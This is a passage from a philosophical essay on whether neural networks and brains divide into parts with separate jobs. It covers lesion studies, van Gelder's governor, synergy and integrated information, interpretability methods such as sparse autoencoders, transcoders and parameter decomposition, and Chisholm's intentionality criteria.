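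Researchers have produced the effect in larger networks built to model reading disorders. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, studied a condition in which people with brain damage misread words as others with related meanings, such as "river" as "ocean". These patients usually read concrete words better than abstract ones, but a few show the opposite pattern. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examined a network with separate layers for spelling, meaning and pronunciation, but no separate component for concrete or abstract words. Damage to the connections leading from spelling mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to a set of connections that helped the network settle on a definite meaning mainly impaired concrete words. But random damage to either set could produce either pattern.

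Bechtel accepted that such networks refute the direct inference from a double dissociation to separate pathways, but he added that they produce the effect because their parts do different things. This fits Plaut's main result, since the two sets of connections had different roles, though neither role was specific to concrete words. It fits the results of random damage less well. Damage to the same set of connections can produce opposite patterns, so the difference must depend on which connections are hit. A neuropsychologist with one patient of each type couldn't tell whether the damage was to different sets of connections or to different connections within one set. However, simple networks in which every hidden unit takes part in every task do not seem to produce genuine double dissociations. A double dissociation is therefore still some evidence that a network is divided, though not into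 the parts that the names of the impaired tasks suggest.

Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot be a general rule for discovering modules. He thinks evidence from damage can still rule out theories, and that even a single dissociation can be enough if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it. For example, some people with phonological dyslexia read familiar words well but struggle with made-up ones, and some connectionist models of reading have difficulty reproducing that pattern.

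Damaging a part of a system shows what the system can't do without it, under the conditions tested. To work out the part's job, Bechtel and Richardson recommend using several kinds of damage together, and they regard the account as complete only when it also explains how the parts interact in normal operation. Stimulating a part has similar weaknesses, because it also puts the system in an abnormal state.

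### A network that divided its own work

Training can produce a division of labour, as Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto showed in an early demonstration (1991). As Bechtel describes it, their system contained three separate feedforward networks and a gating network that determined which of the three responded to each input. The system had to identify either a letter or its location. By the end of training, a network without hidden units handled the location task, and one with hidden units handled the identification task.

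Networks without hidden units are much more limited. For example, they cannot compute exclusive or. Yet the system received no information about which task could be performed without hidden units. The arrangement also reduced catastrophic interference, in which learning one task overwrites the weights that another task depends on.

The designers supplied the three networks and the gate, so learning determined which network did which job, but not the division into separate networks. *Emergence in the brain, Part II* treats artificial networks as the typical case of the opposite arrangement, in which undifferentiated units learn a task together and the function is distributed among them. Most networks do start that way, but their units may not stay undifferentiated, because units that begin with the same equation can acquire very different weights. Many current language models contain a similar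 gate, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, but a subnetwork can be used on different occasions from the others without having a job that anyone could describe.

### The steam governor

Some philosophers and psychologists think the search for separate jobs is the wrong approach to minds. In 1995 Tim van Gelder argued for this using the example of James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and move a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows down, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

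Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computerised one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates an adjustment to the valve, makes the adjustment and starts again. We could assign each step to its own component. In Watt's governor, the speed of the engine and the angle of the arms influence each other continuously rather than in steps. Van Gelder thought such systems called for equations that describe how the whole changes over time.

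Bechtel replied that Watt's governor divides into three components that work by different physical principles. Steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. We could test each component alone, for instance by spinning the spindle at a known speed and measuring the angle of the arms. Their influence on one another doesn't prevent this, as we found with the pair of units that pass a pulse back and forth.

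Van Gelder was also right, as Bechtel acknowledges, that the parts of Watt's governor don't match the steps of the computerised one. No part compares the actual speed with the desired speed, because the shape of the linkage does that job. Someone who looked for a comparing component and didn't find one might wrongly conclude that the governor had no parts with jobs.

The dispute also bears on intentionality. Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, partly because the angle always lags slightly behind the speed. Bechtel answered that the valve uses the angle in place of the speed, which is why Watt put the arms there, and that the lag makes the angle a slightly inaccurate representation, but still a representation. If we accept a function theory of content, finding out what a component does for the rest of the system is part of finding out what its states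 are about. The governor's content might still be derived, since Watt gave it its purpose.

### Explanations that mention no part's job

The psychologist Guy van Orden and colleagues inferred from the dense wiring of the brain that it works as a single whole. Bechtel thought they had overlooked integrated systems. In the macaque, Daniel Felleman and David van Essen identified 32 visual areas joined by roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Yet different areas respond mainly to colour, shape or movement.

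In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that explaining something by its mechanism just means decomposing and localising it, and that some good explanations in neuroscience do neither. These explanations rely on the shape of an entire network and on how activity moves through it.

For example, six units might form a ring in which a signal takes one step to pass between neighbours. The average distance between two units is then 1.8 steps. Connecting one pair of opposite units reduces the average to about 1.67, so a signal will tend to spread faster. The average distance is a property of the whole ring, and we can use it to explain the faster spread without knowing whether any of the units detects edges or stores names. Charles Rathkopf gives the more realistic example of disease, which spreads quickly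 through a population when most people's contacts know each other but a few links connect distant groups.

These are real explanations, and they don't assign jobs to parts. But they explain speed and spread, not why a network labels one photograph a dog and another a wolf. To explain that, we would need to know what passes along the connections. So Silberstein and Chemero may be right that some explanations violate decomposition, but we might still be able to decompose the same system to answer a different question about it.

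### Parts whose jobs change

Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, accepts almost everything that critics of decomposition say about the brain. He agrees that a brain area's function can change with circumstances and can depend on rapid interactions with other areas and on the layout of the network, but he denies that decomposition therefore fails. He thinks these facts refute only what he calls atomism, the view that each part has a function we can specify with little reference to the rest of the system, and that explanation must always proceed from those fixed functions to the whole. The inferences he rejects include Boogerd and colleagues' argument that simpler subsystems can't predict the whole.

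He proposes a contextualist alternative with two conditions. First, we must be able to say what function a part performs within a given context. Second, different parts must differ in how their functions vary across contexts.

A threshold unit can meet the first condition. For example, a unit could fire when x1 + x2 + c exceeds 1.5, where c is a signal from elsewhere in the network. When c is 0, the unit fires only if x1 and x2 are both on. When c is 1, it fires if at least one of them is on. With the same weights, it does the job of h2 in the first case and of h1 in the second.

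An atomist could correctly reply that the unit has a single job in both contexts, which is to fire when at least two of its three inputs are on. Burnston argues that no such description is available for the brain. His main example is area MT, which neuroscientists long regarded as a motion detector. About 94 per cent of its cells also respond selectively to depth. The two responses are statistically independent, so the area can register the depth of something that isn't moving. The same cells do both, so dividing the area in two wouldn't separate the jobs. "Processes visual information" would cover motion and depth, but it would also cover every other visual area. Burnston also cites a review by Michael Anderson in which the average area of the cortex took part in at least nine types of task.

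Burnston points to the rhythms of electrical activity in the surrounding tissue to explain how one group of cells could do two jobs without confusion. The cells might fire at the same overall rate for a light stimulus and a dark one, but at the peak of the rhythm for dark and at its trough for light. Other brain areas could then respond selectively to one timing or the other. The rest of the brain helps to determine which job the cells are doing, but we can still identify that job.

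Contextualism would be too easy to satisfy if we treated every input as a separate context, because any unit would then have a "job" in each one, namely whatever it happened to do. Burnston guards against this by looking for generalisations that hold across many contexts. For example, MT represents depth in both moving and stationary objects. For a network, the natural requirement is that a job we assign on the basis of some inputs should correctly predict what the part does on new ones, which a list of past responses would not do.

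### Synergy

We might try to measure how far a network is more than the sum of its parts, instead of looking for parts with separate jobs. One such measure is synergy, the information that several parts carry together but not separately. Synergy is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose all four combinations of inputs to the exactly-one function are equally common. The output is then on half the time, so learning it gives us 1 bit. If we know only whether x1 is on or off, the output is still equally likely to be on or off, because it also depends on x2. The same holds if we know only x2. So each input alone carries 0 bits about the output, but together they carry the full 1 bit. All the information is synergistic, even though we fully understand the mechanism.

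The score depends on which parts we measure. The hidden unit h1 is off in a quarter of cases, and whenever it is off, the output is off too. Each hidden unit, h1 or h2, carries about 0.31 bits of information about the output on its own. The hidden units have already partly combined the inputs, which the measurement at the inputs doesn't capture.

The synergy score also changes with the inputs we choose, even when the network stays the same. If each input is independently on only 10 per cent of the time, the output usually matches either one of them, so each input alone carries about 0.21 bits out of a total of 0.68. A high synergy score therefore means that we need to consider certain variables together for a certain range of inputs. It can't show whether the network has components that combine them in an intelligible way.

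### Integrated information

A second measure compares a whole system with the pieces it is cut into. It comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a theory of consciousness. A simple early version takes the information that the system's present state gives about its next state, and subtracts the information that each piece's present state gives about that piece's own next state.

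If two units, A and B, copy each other at every step, (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). When the four possible states are equally likely, the pair's present state carries 2 bits of information about its next state. But A's next state depends entirely on B, so A's present state carries 0 bits about it, and the same is true of B. Cutting the system into separate units therefore loses both bits. If each unit copied itself instead, the pair would still carry 2 bits, but each unit alone would carry 1, so the cut would lose nothing.

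The official theory uses a more complicated calculation, which requires the two sides of any cut to affect each other. Influence in a feedforward network runs only one way, so its official score is zero whatever the network can do. The exactly-one network therefore gets the lowest possible score for integration, even though it gets the highest possible score for synergy between its inputs.

A network with loops can score above zero, but we can always build a loop-free network that does the same thing over a finite run. To unfold three steps of the copying pair, we use four layers of two units. The first layer holds the starting state, and each later unit copies the opposite unit in the layer before. If the first layer holds (1, 0), the next three layers hold (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same states the pair goes through over time. The unfolded version needs eight units instead of two, and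 its official score is zero.

In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this to object to the theory as an account of consciousness. They argued that no experiment based on what a system does could distinguish the two versions. Defenders can answer that consciousness depends on a system's physical causes and effects, not on its behaviour. That answer may save the theory, but it also means the score is no evidence of irreducible behaviour. Both versions of the copying network produce the same states in the same order, and we can say exactly what every unit does in both.

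## How much of a language model has been explained by taking it apart

Researchers who want to divide a language model into parts with separate jobs first have to decide what counts as a part. Individual units are the obvious choice because the model's design already separates them. Much recent work looks for other kinds of parts, because a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

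### Why single units make poor parts

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input. Two units allow only two perpendicular directions, but they can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart.

Suppose two units represent three features, with A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer reads how active a feature is by multiplying the two units' values by the feature's two numbers and adding the products. When only A is active, the units hold (1, 0), so the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are both −0.5. A rectifier, a fixed function that replaces negative numbers with 0, then removes the two false readings.

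| Active features | Unit values | Readings for A, B, C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active at once, each appears at half its true strength, and when all three are active they cancel out. This matters little if features are rare. If each is independently active on 1 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that small networks do learn such arrangements when features are rare enough. Larger networks have room for far more features, because a thousand-dimensional space contains an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

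Someone who studied the second unit alone would find that it goes up for B and down for C, and might look in vain for something B and C have in common. In some parts of a language model, individual units have no special status. One is the residual stream, a shared list of numbers through which the layers communicate by adding their results. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the arithmetic of this list distinguishes one axis from another. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model would do exactly the same thing.

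Barez and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis. Units can respond to a mixture of unrelated things even when the network has enough units for all its features, so mixed responses don't prove that superposition caused them.

### A small network explained in full

Park's example, the network that learned modular arithmetic, shows how far an explanation can go when a network is divided into better parts. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer attention network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. It learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got the rest right too.

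Nanda and colleagues found that it adds numbers by adding rotations. On a clock face, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, we can add a turn of 150 degrees to one of 270, which gives 420. That is one full circle and 60 degrees, the position of 2 o'clock. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w is the size of one step, and combines two numbers according to these identities:

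cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last layer then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With one step size, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. On the clock, it scores 1 and they score 0.87. If we add a second score that uses steps of 150 degrees, the neighbours get −0.87 on it, so their total is 0. The right answer now totals 2, and the next-highest answers, two hours away, total 1. With 113 numbers, a single step size would give a lead of only about 0.0015; the trained network used five step sizes.

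Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing some of the 56 possible step sizes from the network's output. Performance fell when they removed any of the five that the network uses according to the account, but it did not fall when they removed the other 51. This is good evidence for the account because it predicted which removals would matter.

Each of the five is spread across many hidden units. The network does divide into parts with separate jobs, but an investigator who looked only at individual units would have missed them. The account also covers only the network they trained. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same task solve it by a different method.

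A language model is much harder to explain this way. Nobody can list all its inputs, and there is no textbook formula to compare its workings with. Researchers therefore need ways to find its parts without knowing in advance what it is computing.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the language model's activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It takes an activation pattern h, calculates a strength for each feature, and rebuilds the pattern by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. In the 120-degree example, it would need three features for the two units and would turn the pattern (1, 0) into the strengths 1, 0 and 0. In practice, researchers use many more features than the model has dimensions.

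Training minimises the squared difference between h and the rebuilt pattern, plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The second term keeps most strengths at 0, but it also makes the others too low. For example, if a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the estimated strength z that minimises (1 − z)² + 0.2z is 0.9. Later designs reduce this problem by limiting the number of active features directly.

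Researchers can test how much an autoencoder captures by putting its rebuilt activations back into the model and letting the model continue. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites such a test on GPT-4, in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer. The altered model predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had after 10 per cent of its training computation. The loss in performance was smaller than that figure suggests, because a model learns fastest early in training and improves slowly later. Still, the features left out something the model needed, even though the autoencoder replaced only one layer.

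A larger autoencoder usually rebuilds activations better, but this may not reveal anything new about the model. The autoencoder may have replaced one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. At the extreme, it could have a separate feature for every training example, so its features would just list the data. Barez and colleagues add that autoencoders can find features that make sense to people even where there is no superposition. Autoencoders can also learn duplicate features, and their features can differ from one training run to the next.

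### Features that need more than one dimension

Autoencoders usually assume that each feature is a single direction with a strength. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that don't fit this assumption. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they fall into two groups of one of these kinds:

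- The groups are statistically independent. For example, one coordinate might record how formal a text is, and the other how long it is, with neither telling us anything about the other.
- At most one group is active at a time. For example, one coordinate might vary only in French text and the other only in computer code.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducibly multi-dimensional. Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature came to meeting them.

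Their best-known example is the days of the week, which several language models arrange roughly in a circle. In an idealised version, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two aren't independent. For most days, both coordinates are also nonzero. Both facts hold however we rotate the circle.

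Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and replaced each model's position on the circle with the position for another day. The answers tended to change accordingly.

"Irreducible" here means that we should treat the circle as one part with two dimensions, not as two parts. It doesn't mean that the circle resists explanation. In fact, the circle helps explain how a model could count days, by adding rotations as the modular network does. An autoencoder that allows only single directions might use a separate feature for each of the seven days, which would hide the cycle that connects them.

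### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but not how the model gets from one state to the next. A transcoder is a network that imitates one of these steps. It takes the input to a block of hidden units and learns to predict the block's output, again using a large set of features that are mostly inactive.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced every block of hidden units in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

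To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also added back whatever the transcoder had got wrong, as "error nodes", and held attention at its values from the original run. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the connecting weight. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. An attribution graph is a diagram of the largest contributions, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

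*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best-known of these graphs. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles the result Gurnee and colleagues obtained by a different method when they swapped "spider" for "ant", and it strengthens the case that such intermediate steps are real.

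The error nodes guarantee that the replacement matches the original on a single prompt, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. These nodes contain everything the transcoder missed, and nobody knows what most of that is. The graph also takes attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

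A transcoder can also give the right output by a different method from the original block's. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it is much wider than the block it replaces and may have a different kind of unit, so it can perform calculations that the original couldn't. The two exclusive-or networks in the first section differ in the same way, as they agree on every input but reach the answer by different steps.

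### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing the model's own weights. A weight matrix is a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into the next. We can write any weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures the strength of one direction in the incoming list and adds a multiple of another direction to the outgoing list. Any selection of subcomponents adds up to a set of weights that the original design could have had.

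There is some evidence that decomposition can recover real mechanisms. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a two-layer network to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token that had followed it. The network first has to record, at the position after the marker, which token came before. Then, at the end of the sequence, it has to find that position and copy its token. The decomposition recovered both steps, using one subcomponent for each of five matrices and 11 for the sixth, which had to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens.

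Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the company Goodfire, extended the method to a complete language model. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million weights, and it learned from a public collection of text called the Pile. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 turned out to do anything, and trained these to meet four requirements:

- The subcomponents add up to the original weights. A leftover term makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
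- The model needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, barely changes the output.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is much stricter than requiring that all the unneeded parts can be removed together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score for a token and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so both are in use.

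The requirement also rules out a kind of decomposition that explains nothing about how the model works. For each training example, someone could make up a separate set of weights that gave the right output for that example alone. Running only the matching set would reproduce the model's answers perfectly. But these sets fail the requirement because switching one on for a different example makes the output wrong.

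There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues trained another network to estimate how important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 may run at any strength from 0.3 to 1. During training, the program sets some of these strengths at random and others adversarially, by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction most damages the output. Training changes the subcomponents until they withstand these adjustments.

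### How much the subcomponents recover

On average, the model needed about 205 subcomponents for each token, or about 2 per cent of those that do anything. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text with different selections of subcomponents running. They left out the leftover term, so even with every subcomponent running, the model predicted text slightly less well than the original.

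| What runs | Loss (lower is better) | Training computation recovered (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82 |
| Needed ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

The last column compares each version with the original at an earlier stage of its training, as in the GPT-4 test. The difference looks smaller when measured by loss. A loss of 2.71 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 6.7 per cent, and a loss of 2.94 means about 5.3 per cent. So a fiftieth of the parts is enough on any one token to keep most of the model's predictive performance, but leaving out the rest makes its predictions worse.

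The gap is larger in the adversarial test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the output probabilities and the original model's, which is 0 when they are identical. After 20 rounds of searching for damaging removals, the divergence was 0.83, which corresponds to probabilities that typically differ by a factor of about 2.3. It was 3.8 after 80 rounds and 40 after 320, when the output had little to do with the original. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore changes the output a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, since a determined search can exploit tiny side effects that would never matter in practice. But they say theirs should be more robust, and they haven't settled on how much robustness is enough.

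The decomposition did better than transcoders on feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features in comparable transcoders grew almost in proportion to the space available. This is some evidence that the number of parts the method finds is a property of the model. The decomposition also lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts, though that advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective.

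### A closing bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes an angle bracket. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", it predicts a closing one with a probability of 0.547. Their graph of this computation contains 158 subcomponents. Some carry information from the opening bracket to the later tokens, and others use it to choose the matching symbol. Removing two subcomponents from the later layers cut the probability to 0.046, and the model began to favour other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. It apparently still had the information that a bracket was open, but not which kind.

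In a weaker test, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a set of subcomponents that could produce the closing bracket with everything else switched off, and 14 were enough. But the prediction failed completely when they partly switched on the other subcomponents in a damaging combination. The 14 include some of the main routes, but a researcher who used only this test would have greatly underestimated how much of the model was involved.

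Even the larger graph is only a partial explanation. It shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on this prompt, but not the rule for how the second responds to the first, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that they have not yet explained the model's computation in that sense. They also have no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent is.

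Bushnaq and colleagues tried to use what they had learned to change the model. One subcomponent was active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon. They edited its output so that the model would follow the colon with an "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked with limited effects elsewhere, which suggests that they had understood what the subcomponent does. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and they say they picked a case that was likely to succeed.

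### Different ways to divide the same weights

Different sets of parts can add up to the same original weights. Suppose the weights pass two numbers through unchanged. We can divide them into one part that passes the first number and another that passes the second. We can also divide them into one part that sends the average of the two numbers to both outputs, and another that adds half their difference (the first minus the second) to the first output and subtracts it from the second. On the input (1, 0), the averaging part gives (0.5, 0.5) and the other gives (0.5, −0.5), which add up to (1, 0). Both divisions reproduce the original output on every input.

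Requiring few parts can decide between the two divisions, but the answer depends on which inputs are common. If the inputs are usually (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first division needs one part at a time and the second needs two. If they are usually (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. If every combination is equally common, neither division is better.

Decompositions of the four-layer language model vary when the same method starts from different random values. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report that the average similarity between best-matching directions from different runs was 0.48 for what the subcomponents write and 0.51 for what they read, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. These directions are much closer than random directions in such a large space would be, but they are far from identical.

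This could mean that the model can be divided in several equally good ways, or only that the search often stops before finding the best one. Vigouroux and Sharkey give some evidence for the second possibility. They decomposed only what the model uses to complete two common lines of Python code, which import numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd", and two runs agreed strongly. They also decomposed what it uses for each line separately, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition had a close match in at least one of the separate ones. But two lines of code are a much easier problem than all of English, so this doesn't show that runs of a full decomposition would also agree.

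If a model has two mechanisms for the same task, a decomposition might leave one out, just as the exactly-one network works the same with either copy of h2 removed. Christensen and Smith warn of the opposite error, in which a decomposition covers little of the model and uses its own spare parts to perform calculations the model doesn't.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a way to choose between explanations. An explanation must describe each part of the model well enough for someone to reconstruct what that part does, to within a chosen margin of error. This excludes explanations that only copy the model's outputs. The best explanation is the shortest that meets this standard, so the choice still depends on how much error the investigator will tolerate. Suppose one explanation takes 100 bits and needs 50 bits of corrections,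 while another takes 300 bits and needs none. An investigator should choose the first if they can tolerate 50 bits of error, and otherwise the second. Gauderis and colleagues accept that what counts as short also depends on who has to understand the explanation.

This kind of disagreement doesn't make a network irreducible. We can correctly describe the same position by latitude and longitude or by distance and direction from a landmark. But the disagreement does undermine the claim that a particular subcomponent is a real part of the model, unless independent methods keep finding it.

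### Where the labels come from

Pafla and colleagues worry that much of what researchers claim to discover in a model comes from categories the researchers imposed on it. In the Dallas example, Anthropic's researchers grouped many separate features by hand into a single item labelled "Texas".

The swap to California is a partial answer. If the "Texas" group were an arbitrary collection of features, replacing it would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento", and this result doesn't depend on what the researchers called the group. But the swap doesn't show that "Texas" is the best name. The same features might also respond to cowboys or the oil industry, which a test about capitals would not reveal.

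Labels for subcomponents can be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to write many of their labels, but it missed that two subcomponents mainly respond to the position just after the start of a text. The researchers could not work out what another subcomponent responded to. In a separate test, they had a language model pick the odd one out from several examples that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't. Success shows that the other examples have something in common, but that may not be the property the label describes.

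A better test of a label is whether it predicts something the investigator hasn't seen. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for every subcomponent the four-layer model uses to process CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638. A model made from these alone still predicted CSS fairly well, but it was much worse at every other language they tried, and in English it kept producing "the". When they removed certain subcomponents that were active mainly on CSS, the original model got worse at CSS and stayed the same elsewhere. The label "used for CSS" predicted the results of both experiments.

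The researchers also swapped the outputs of two pairs of subcomponents in a larger, 12-layer model. The model then predicted "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", while its predictions on other text hardly changed. The training procedure had never rewarded subcomponents for being swappable, so this is good evidence that the researchers had found real connections, at least for two short phrases the model had memorised.

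### From small models to large ones

The largest of these decomposed models is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One of the models in the addition tests described earlier, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 2,600 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Small models may also be unusually easy to explain, because they can do so little. Bushnaq and colleagues were struck by how many of their model's parts deal with closing brackets, and they suggest this is one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well.

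Whether the findings apply to other models depends on what different models have in common. Barez and colleagues distinguish between models that learn similar methods and models that learn similar inner representations. The evidence for similar methods is decent, since researchers keep finding the same patterns of attention and the same small circuits in different models. The evidence for similar representations is weaker, and recent studies have found it fragile. Researchers who have explained one model may therefore know what to look for in another, but not where it is or how the other model encodes it.

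Barez and colleagues report that the field has many working tools, but that researchers have not rigorously proved any of its main hypotheses, including superposition and the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Each hypothesis seems to hold in some settings and fail in others. Some researchers still aim to explain a whole model, while others now use whatever partial understanding helps with a practical task.

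### What would count as evidence of irreducibility

The behaviour of these models follows from their weights, so the remaining dispute is over whether they divide into parts with separate functions. Large error nodes and unstable decompositions can't settle this, because we would expect them whether a model has no such parts or has parts that researchers haven't found yet.

A more informative experiment would measure how a model's performance recovers as researchers switch on more of its parts, starting with the most important ones for each input. If the parts have separate jobs, a small share of them should restore most of the performance, as 2 per cent did in the four-layer model. If they do not, performance should stay poor until nearly all of them are on.

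A result of the second kind would be convincing only if it held for every reasonable choice of parts. The circle of weekdays, for example, seems to resist division if the parts must be single directions, but it is simple if they can be planes. The method would also have to find separate mechanisms that researchers had planted in a network of similar size. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran such a check on a toy network with 100 known mechanisms. They looked for the ones that handle three particular inputs and recovered exactly those three. A method that had passed only at that scale might fail on a large model because the search was too hard. If larger searches kept reducing the unexplained remainder, the explanation would merely be unfinished.

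A mathematical proof that a network is indivisible could be stronger, but it would have to show more than that the network's behaviour has no short description. Suppose a network has memorised random yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, and too few short descriptions to cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so almost certainly no description of the answers is much shorter than the list itself. But the network might store each answer separately, in which case it would divide into 1,000 parts, each with a very simple job. To prove it indivisible, we would have to show that no way of dividing the weights would let anyone erase one answer without spoiling many of the others.

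## Whether a mechanical account can replace talk of beliefs and goals

Suppose researchers knew what every part of a large network did. People might still say that the network believes Paris is in France, or that it wants to finish its task. Talking this way might restate the mechanical account, add something to it, or be a habit that we could drop without losing anything.

### Sentences that resist translation

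Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, turned Brentano's claim about the mental into a claim about sentences. He called a simple sentence intentional if it has any of three marks:

- It mentions something, but neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists or that it doesn't. Diogenes can look for an honest man whether or not there are any, but he can't sit in his tub unless there is a tub.
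- It contains a clause, but neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" leaves open whether there are.
- It can become false when we replace a name with another name for the same thing. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. They did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, although he was the same man.

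Chisholm held that we can describe everything non-psychological without intentional sentences. To describe believing or wanting, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we need for nothing else. For example, we could avoid saying that a man takes something to be a deer by saying that his "perceptual environment" is "deer-inclusive", but we would have invented those terms only to describe minds, so this rewording does not refute his thesis.

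People say that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12. Chisholm replied that we can easily say the same thing without "knows", by saying that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, the register produces a slip marked 12. Similarly, saying that the exactly-one network "knows that exactly one input is on" means only that its output is 1 when exactly one input is on.

Chisholm thought no such translation works for people. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition an object must meet before the speaker will apply the word to it. But suppose Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund". The fox has met the condition, so "Hund" would be true of foxes as well as dogs. Counting only what Karl says more often than not doesn't solve the problem, because if this is the only fox he ever meets, his word "Fuchs" would not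 apply to foxes. The obvious fix is to require that Karl believes the animal to be a dog, but then the definition relies on belief, which it was supposed to explain.

The same circularity arises with a language model. We might translate "the model believes that Paris is in France" as "if a user asks which country Paris is in, the model outputs 'France'". But the model may give another answer when a user asks it to play a character who is bad at geography. If we add "unless it is pretending", we use another intentional term, "pretending".

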